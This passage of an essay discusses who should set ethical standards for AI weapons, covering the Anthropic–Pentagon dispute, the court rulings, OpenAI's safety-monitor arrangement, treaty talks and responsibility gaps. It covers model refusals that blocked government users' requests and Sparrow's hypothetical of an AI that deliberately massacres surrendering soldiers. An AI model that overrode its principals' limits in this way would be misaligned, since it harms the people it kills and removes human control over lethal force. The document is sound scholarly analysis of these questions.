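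An open refusal comes closer to a veto when there are fewer suppliers. If each capable supplier independently has a 50% chance of refusing a job, the chance that all refuse is about 3% with five suppliers and 50% with one. In practice, AI companies' decisions are not independent, since they employ similar people with similar worries. If one company were far ahead in building AGI, its refusal could decide whether a country had an AGI weapon.

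Makers also know things their customers don't. The engineers who calibrated the drone's software may know that, in a town with few fighters, its score of 0.9 greatly overstates the chance that a person is a fighter. If the army insists on using the software there, the engineers have good reason to withhold it, and the legality of that use would be a poor excuse for staying quiet.

The most fundamental objection is that a lawful act can still be unethical. In 1948, when an army could still lawfully execute hostages in some circumstances, a company that refused to supply the execution squads would have been right. Law also lags behind technology, because legislatures rarely forbid what nobody can yet do. The argument from accountability is strong when legislators considered a use and allowed it. But a use may also be lawful because they never thought about it, and then a demand for "all lawful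 uses" mostly transfers the choice to the executive, whose own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful.

A maker has a good claim to refuse its own work, openly and in advance, but that doesn't entitle it to set the standard for everyone else. If it refuses, the army still needs a standard for what weapons from more willing suppliers should do.

### The demand for all lawful uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov from March 2025. The terms for military users were looser than the public ones, permitting offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous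 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while both bans were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause.

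Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to the company's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and the military's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

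Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said the Pentagon's latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026).

Common Dreams quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, the two bans would have prevented little that the Pentagon wanted to do, at least for the moment, and the parties were mainly fighting over who had the right to impose them. But Parnell's denial was narrower than it sounds, because a weapon that picks its own targets still involves the person who launches it.

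### Two refusals with different reasons

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he argued that AI can assemble this scattered data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He wrote that, to the extent that such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

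Amodei refused to power fully autonomous weapons mainly because the most capable models were not yet reliable enough and the necessary guardrails didn't exist. He described partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, as vital to the defence of democracy, and he thought that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

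This objection is much narrower than the ones about dignity or acting for the right reasons, because it could disappear once the models and safeguards were good enough. He also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Even so, deciding whether a system is reliable enough is partly a judgement about values, as is setting a firing threshold. If Claude picked the wrong target 5% of the time and tired soldiers did so 20%, a government could reasonably prefer Claude. The company's expertise qualifies it to estimate the error rate, but not to decide whether that rate is acceptable for the country.

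A company can still decide what is acceptable for its own product. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide something that put soldiers and civilians at risk, a standard we expect of ordinary manufacturers. A company that refuses on these grounds isn't claiming the government's authority, just as an engineer who refuses to certify a bridge isn't claiming to run the transport ministry.

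The ban on autonomous warfare was also a weak form of control because it depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. The California court found that, for Claude Gov, the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model or enforce the policy technically. Claude Gov had some of Anthropic's training and a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

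### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for classified work on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It also publishes part of the contract, which is more permissive than the red lines suggest.

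| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Bans use in lethal autonomous warfare | Allows all lawful purposes, but bars independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | Bans mass surveillance of Americans | Bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws |
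| Enforcement | A contractual promise | Contract terms, cloud-only use, OpenAI's own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

The contract's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where another rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human approval of each shot. If no other rule requires human control, the clause would allow a model to choose targets within limits that a commander had set.

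OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. The Pentagon can use it only through the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is plausible for a drone operating where the enemy jams radio signals. But a model in a data centre could pick targets and send them to a hundred drones over a working link, so keeping the model in the cloud rules out only some autonomous weapons. As another safeguard, OpenAI itself runs and updates software that can check whether users are crossing a red line.

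This gives OpenAI more practical power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. If the Pentagon's only fear were that a supplier could interrupt its work, OpenAI's deal should have worried it more. The difference seems to be that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. This comparison depends partly on OpenAI's own account of its deal. According to a leaked memo that the court quotes, Amodei told his staff that the safety layer was "safety theater".

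OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. On 2 March OpenAI published additional contract wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This addresses the gap in the law that Amodei had complained about. So a company won a restriction that Congress hadn't passed, though the contract protects Americans only from misuse of OpenAI's system.

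### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. In formal decisions dated 3 March, he relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in separate courts.

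In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in her case, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The government did not rebut the evidence that Anthropic could do neither. A model doesn't change once the Pentagon has it, and any replacement must pass tests by the Pentagon and outside cloud providers before operational use.

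According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press. Judge Lin held that punishing the company for its criticism was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process, and that the designation was arbitrary and exceeded the statute. She had reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage, because on 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

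The government's best evidence of a private veto was a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Having to call a supplier during an attack would be a real problem for a commander. However, offering to make exceptions is different from demanding to approve operations, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policies. She also recognised that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

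The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered the case under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It reasoned that financial harm to one company weighed less than having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

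The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he didn't think "manipulate" required a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority based its decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

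| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| Requires a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted over a contract term, not over speech |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

### Whether training a refusal is manipulation

The majority based its opinion on the developer's influence over its model and on the model's record of refusing. Anthropic did influence Claude, since it chose much of the training that shaped Claude's behavior. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical summary, reports that the court also relied on the possibility of Anthropic updating the software, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

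*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects that Anthropic had resolved these problems. In one incident that the government raised in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

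The fear behind the ruling is reasonable. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overconstrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. A refusal built into a model is more dangerous than a contract clause because, in an emergency, a commander can break a contract and deal with the legal dispute later, but she can't use a missile defence system that has stopped working.

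But every developer shapes its model through training, and every language model sometimes refuses or misunderstands. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a good reason to test models carefully, and perhaps to keep them out of some systems altogether, but a weak one for singling out one supplier, particularly one that had stated its restrictions in advance.

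In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. In National Law Review's example, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a risk because it can deny the government access.

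The ruling could also affect the design of weapons that can refuse. A careful army would benefit from a weapon that holds fire and asks another officer to look when a man may be surrendering. If the Pentagon orders that behaviour, it is part of the specification, but if the supplier trains it in on its own moral judgment, the majority's reading might make it a supply chain risk. This is consistent with the view that the state should set the standard, but it makes the safeguard depend on the Pentagon thinking to request it.

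Seventeen former national security officials made a related argument in a brief of 20 October. They warned that companies can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, MeriTalk reports. The effect may be smaller than they fear, since OpenAI kept its safety software and got a contract. But a company considering a new restriction now has to take into account the chance of losing all its military business, and perhaps its contractors' business.

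Neither court ruled on whether a machine should select human targets. The Cato Institute notes that Lin said in an earlier decision that questions about autonomous weapons and the extent of lawful uses were not for her court to answer in this case. Cato thinks Congress should answer them. Katsas's majority wrote that the president and the defense secretary must balance the competing risks. This answers who decides whether the Pentagon uses Claude but leaves open whether they would decide well.

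On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

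Both rulings stand for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes a permanent injunction in California and a FASCSA designation that remains in force. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling blocks the wider ban on the rest of the government and on contractors' unrelated business.

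### What American rules require

A company that agrees to all lawful uses needs to know what the law forbids, and American law contains little specifically about autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict applies, but the more specific rules are in Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy rather than an act of Congress.

The Directive requires realistic testing and a legal review as well as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before the military develops them and again before it fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, if the military need is urgent.

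None of this prohibits a drone that hunts for armed men in a district. A commander could argue that she exercised appropriate judgement when she chose the area, the hour and the firing threshold. Another officer could think that only a person watching the video could judge whether a man had surrendered. The word "appropriate" is useful because a gun defending a ship and a drone over a town need different amounts of human attention, but it also allows both officers to claim they are following the Directive.

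Hegseth's January memo made this vagueness more important, though the memo's effect is open to dispute. It may only stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions, with the Directive still binding everyone inside the Pentagon. But the Directive is a rule the department wrote for itself, not a law in the ordinary sense, and the department can change it. A use that the Directive restricts today may therefore become an acceptable "lawful use" without a vote in Congress. The White House has already ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive.

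OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen the restrictions on its models. The published wording supports this most clearly for the testing requirement, which cites the Directive with its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control mentions only what "law, regulation, or Department policy requires" and has no date, so its effect after a policy change is less certain.

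Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes the Directive, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement specifies what level of human judgement is appropriate.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 is the obvious place to say so. The Senate panel's draft that Liang described would define the phrase, but it binds nobody unless both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Negotiators often remove provisions before then.

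A statutory definition would strengthen the case for deferring to the government, because legislators would have debated the standard in public and a new defense secretary couldn't quietly replace it. The statute probably still wouldn't set a number for L, but Congress could require the Pentagon to set one for each type of mission and report it, possibly in secret, to the committees that oversee the military. Legislators may be no more willing than ministers to assign a number to a civilian's life, but they can at least require someone with authority to take formal responsibility for the number.

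### The talks in Geneva and New York

A national law restrains only one side in a war, but a treaty could restrain enemies as well. That would ease the fear that a careful country will lose to a careless one.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has more than 120 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote and a majority can pass a resolution, but resolutions there don't create binding law.

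The difference shows in the results. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging the Geneva group to complete the elements of an agreement with future negotiations in mind. The United States and Russia voted against it. A year later, the convention's review conference extended the talks by two years but did not commit states to a binding treaty. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for such a treaty by 2026.

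Many states favour a treaty that would prohibit weapons nobody can use without breaking the law of armed conflict, and regulate the rest through limits on targets, area and duration and requirements for human control. The regulations would matter more than the prohibition, which would add little because using such weapons is already illegal. A limit of one hour and a few square kilometres of front line would have kept the drone away from the man beside the house, however its software classified him. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC recommends, would also have protected him, and would have been easier to check than a rule about appropriate judgement.

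The United States, Russia, India and Israel have long resisted a new binding treaty. American and Russian diplomats have argued that existing law is adequate, and the United States has preferred voluntary commitments. China has supported a ban in principle, but in 2022 it proposed a narrow definition of unacceptable weapons. A weapon would have to meet several conditions, including that nobody could stop it once it was running, and almost no military would want such a weapon.

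Some of this resistance is reasonable. An inspector can count missiles, but autonomy may be a software setting that a soldier can change overnight. A country that obeyed the treaty could face an enemy that had only pretended to.

The governments with the most interest in autonomous weapons also have the most influence over whether the law restricts them, which weakens the claim that makers should supply whatever is lawful. A government that opposes a treaty while demanding that its suppliers permit all lawful uses is helping to decide which uses are lawful. Companies can still have good reasons to defer to it, but the absence of a ban is poor evidence that the world's governments examined these weapons and found them acceptable.

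Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban still changed behaviour among its members and made the weapon less acceptable elsewhere, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, since drones are more useful than mines in many places where those countries expect to fight.

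### The public conscience

The Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, is international law's provision for cases that no treaty covers. It leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons violate both. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules, and no court has used it to ban a weapon.

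Surveys are one way to find out what the public conscience dictates, if that does matter. Ipsos polled people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020, and 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, while 21% supported it. In the United States, which has resisted a treaty, a survey published by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in 2013 found 55% opposed and 26% in favour.

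These figures, though, date from before most people had used a language model or seen footage of drones hunting soldiers in Ukraine. They also depend on what people have in mind when they answer. In Horowitz's experiments, Americans were more supportive of the weapons when they would protect American troops. That is when a government would want to use them, so a question that doesn't mention the troops may overstate how much opposition would survive in a war. It's also doubtful that a view counts as a "dictate" of conscience when 61% of people hold it and a change of wording can weaken it.

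The surveys are more useful as evidence in an argument about democracy than in one about the Martens clause. The best reason to let governments set the standard is that they answer to voters. If most voters oppose these weapons, a government that resists a treaty owes them an explanation, and it can't invoke the voters' authority to silence a company that shares their view. It may have a good explanation, such as an enemy who would ignore the treaty. Researchers could improve the surveys by giving people both that explanation and the arguments for a ban, and then asking them again.

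## Who answers when the weapon does wrong

Suppose the drone fires while the man is still carrying the long object, and he turns out to be a farmer with a hoe. Whoever set the drone's standard for when to shoot seems to owe his family an answer. That could be the engineers, the drone itself, the commander who sent it or the government that approved it, depending on who should define ethical action for weapons. But some philosophers think that if a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be blamed.

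### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI knows that the soldiers are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument goes roughly as follows:

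1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't answer for this massacre, because they could neither predict nor control it.
3. The commander can't, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
5. So armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow thinks that killing enemies when nobody can answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had called the general problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

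The argument doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon. Sparrow compared the weapons of 2007 to artillery that sometimes lands off target, for which the commander is responsible as usual. He was worried about machines that learn from experience and revise their own aims. He compared these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do.

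### The programmers

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. And if the weapon learns for itself, he thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

A warning passes responsibility to the buyer, so it doesn't leave a responsibility gap. The comparison with parents isn't very convincing either. Programmers, unlike parents, select the training data, test the weapon on a firing range and sell it to an army. If they still can't predict what it will do, they can at least answer for selling it.

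Gülmez (2023), in *Military Robots*, argues that because designers are morally entangled with the weapon, they bear vicarious responsibility, which means answering for what someone or something else did. Courts already hold employers responsible for their employees' actions in this way. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant liable for the full damages.

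This is a good way to decide who pays, but it is less suited to deciding who is guilty, since an employer can owe money for harm a careless driver causes without having done anything wrong. In war, the victims may not get the money. Asaro told Davey that the American military could sue the supplier of a bad weapon, but a person the weapon wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse".

### The machine

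Sparrow considers whether a robot could be punished by docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it. He thinks none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. An army would then gain little by replacing its soldiers with such robots, because it would still be sending persons to die.

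The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step and argues that punishing robots is not absurd. The philosopher Christian List has suggested that AI systems could be responsible in the way corporations are. Courts fine corporations even though corporations feel no pain, but a fine works because it costs the owners money and gives managers a reason to behave. The army owns the drone, so fining the drone would just fine the army indirectly.

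### The commander

Armed forces usually say that the commander answers for the weapon, and international law has a doctrine of command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by her forces if her failure to control them properly led to the crimes and:

- she had effective command and control over the forces
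- she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crimes or about to
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or stop them, or to refer them for investigation

The doctrine fits the drone badly because it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, which a court is unlikely to find in software. A prosecutor would probably have to charge the commander directly for launching the attack and prove what she knew or intended. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness as sufficient in cases about attacks on civilians. But a commander who made a reasonable mistake about the farmer would go free, just as she would if she misidentified him through binoculars.

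Moral responsibility could extend further than criminal law. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame a commander for a choice the machine made. But if a man lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, he is to blame for the bites even though he didn't choose which child it would attack. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also supports this, because when a child soldier kills a civilian, most people blame the adults who armed him.

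This reply works only if the commander was reckless. She is to blame if she sends a weapon that often kills prisoners, but if it almost never does, sending it may have been reasonable and a killing could be nobody's fault. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a case like this, where everyone tries to foresee what could go wrong and the weapon still makes an unlawful attack. But such attacks would be rare, and Sparrow already accepts that some deaths in war are nobody's fault. His conclusion follows only if wrongful killings are common and still surprise everyone responsible for the weapon. That might be true of a new weapon for a few weeks, but an army that fields a weapon without knowing how often it kills prisoners is reckless for that reason alone.

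Sparrow could answer that a deliberate massacre is not an accident, however rare it is. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that such weapons are not wrong in principle. It does sound odd to say that the AI chose to kill the prisoners but isn't responsible for the choice. If it didn't really choose, the people behind it made the decision. But child soldiers make choices for which they are not fully responsible, so the idea isn't obviously incoherent, and the same might be true of an AGI weapon.

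### Signing for the weapon, or living with the gap

An army could require someone to accept responsibility in advance, as Arkin's design does by having the operator type her name. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* discusses Sven Nyholm's similar proposal that human commanders should take responsibility for whatever their robots do wrong. It also reports John Danaher's concerns that a strict rule might punish people who don't deserve it, could discourage useful robots, and is hard to apply to organisations where control is spread among many people.

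Danaher's worry about punishment is the most serious of these. An officer who signs can take on a duty to investigate, explain and perhaps resign, but signing can't make her guilty of something she didn't do. If her suppliers lied to her about the calibration, imprisoning her for the farmer's death would be unjust even though she had agreed to it.

Another response is to accept some gaps. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) places the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller among those who admit that gaps can arise but think the benefits outweigh them in some areas. In the earlier example, over 1,000 attacks, a soldier picked the wrong target 200 times and a weapon 50 times. Suppose someone could answer for all of the soldier's mistakes and nobody for any of the weapon's. It would be hard to tell the 150 people who would live if the weapon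 were used that they should die so that somebody could take the blame. In reality, many of the soldier's mistakes would be honest ones, so his record would have gaps too.

But fear of blame also makes people careful. If commanders lost that fear and ordered four times as many attacks, the weapon would pick the wrong target 200 times and the whole benefit would disappear. So the case for tolerating a gap depends on something other than blame, such as a legal limit on where the weapon may fly, keeping the number of attacks down.

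### Where blame lands

The public and the courts may blame someone philosophers would not. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can be blamed for failures she had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the operator's expense.

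One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters where the trouble started, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to ending the explanation there.

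She also discusses the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. But an operator who spends 20 seconds on a still image before approving the attack on the farmer would be an obvious crumple zone. If she had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake, requiring her approval mostly gives the army someone to blame, even though it seems to close the responsibility gap by having a human make the decision. Sparrow anticipated part of this problem when he asked whether we can still hold a fighter pilot responsible for firing on an aircraft because an AI's display wrongly marked it as hostile.

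### Experiments on blame

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's massacre into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, and a pilot who instead bombs surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human, and for the rest it was an AI. They rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general separately, from 1 to 7. The overall differences, in standard deviations, come from Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft:

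| Whose moral responsibility | Result | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot | Higher for the human than for the AI | 0.89 |
| The general | Higher when he had sent the AI | 0.65 |
| Average of the two | No significant difference | 0.16 |

So participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot but compensated by blaming the general more. The format didn't force them to do this, because they could have given everyone a 1. They also rated the AI above the midpoint of the scale on average, although Sparrow had written that people typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Hellström had more accurately predicted, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, that people would blame robots as the robots became more autonomous.

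Even so, people blamed the general who sent the AI less than they blamed the human pilot. An officer who wants a massacre might therefore be blamed less if he sends a machine than if he flies the aircraft himself. The study used a single story and didn't measure blame for the designers. It also can't show that blaming the general is fair, only that people tend to do it.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to a story about a human user and an AI lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. They judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored its evaluation results for profit or had run no evaluations. The paper contrasts its results with the worry, which it attributes to Reed (2025) among others, that people who deploy sufficiently autonomous AI may no longer be responsible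 for what it does. Participants still held humans responsible, but because adding one human reduced another's share, a commander with many contractors might be held less responsible.

Nguyen and colleagues found that some of the blame can end up with the victim. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases, such as one where an AI deleted a business's data. Each participant divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide it again.

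One participant gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not absorb all of the AI's share. Some of this is rescaling, because the remaining parties' shares grow in proportion when one party drops out. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found blame shifting to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers, including 13 where the victim got more blame.

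These stories were about lawsuits, not war, and in at least one of them the victims helped cause the harm. But investigators who can't blame the drone might instead ask why the farmer was carrying a hoe so close to the fighting.

### The farmer's death

Who should answer for the farmer's death depends partly on why the drone got it wrong. Suppose its threshold for firing was a 0.85 probability that the target was a combatant, and its estimate of 0.9 for this man was accurate. Although nobody could have known that he was a farmer, whoever chose the threshold could have known that the drone would kill some civilians. If it attacks 20 people who each score 0.9, the chance that at least one is a civilian is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The person who chose the threshold should have to defend it to the farmer's family, even if the defence is good.

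Now suppose the engineers had calibrated the software for a front line, so the true probability in this town was only 0.16. About 17 of those 20 people would be civilians, and somebody would probably be at fault. The engineers would be at fault if they concealed the limitation, the commander if they told her and she used the drone there anyway, and the ministry if it bought the drone without asking.

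| Who defines ethical action | Who answers for the farmer | What this leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The engineers, for the threshold and the calibration | The decision to use the drone in this town |
| The machine | The drone | Punishment and compensation |
| People who use force | The commander, for sending the drone there | Faults that the makers hid from her |
| States through law | The government, for approving the drone and its threshold | Personal guilt, and a court where the family can sue |

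Letting the weapon define the ethical standard leaves the most responsibility unassigned. If a drone wrongly kills a man, it can't compensate his family, and no person chose its judgment that he should be killed. People did choose to train and deploy the drone, so they could be held responsible for those choices. Whether the engineers did wrong merely by building it is a separate question.

It is fair to hold the commander responsible only if she could have known what she was doing, which is what the tracing condition is meant to ensure. If she had only a number on a screen to go on, blaming her alone would make her a crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a wider system's failure.

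The government can pay compensation, and the 1977 Additional Protocol makes states liable to do so for violations by their forces. But a reasonable mistake may not be a violation, and the family may have no court that will hear them. The farmer probably had no vote in the country that sent the drone, and that country's voters may never hear of him, which weakens the argument that governments should set the standard because voters can remove them.

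Several of these parties can be responsible at once. Blame doesn't have to add up to 100 as the jurors' percentages do, so engineers who hid a fault are no less guilty because the commander failed to ask about it. An army could at least make sure that a farmer's family knows whom to ask if the drone shoots him. Before the drone takes off, the army could record who set the threshold, who checked the calibration for that district, who chose the district and which office will pay if the drone kills a civilian.

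## Whether making weapons is wrong in general

John Forge, a philosopher of science at Sydney University, thinks the engineers who built the farmer's drone would have done wrong even if it had never been used, and he thinks the same of people who design rifles and tanks. If he is right, building an AGI weapon is wrong in the same way, and we only have to ask whether it is worse. If he is wrong, some weapons are acceptable to make, and we have to compare an AGI weapon with those as well as with the ones that states have banned.

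### Forge's case against weapons research

Forge's *The Morality of Weapons Research* (2019) argues against weapons research, meaning the design of new or improved weapons and of the equipment needed to use them. Forge isn't a pacifist, and his argument does not assume that people or states must never defend themselves. He gives a short version of the argument in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), an exchange with Jai Galliott, an Australian specialist in military ethics.

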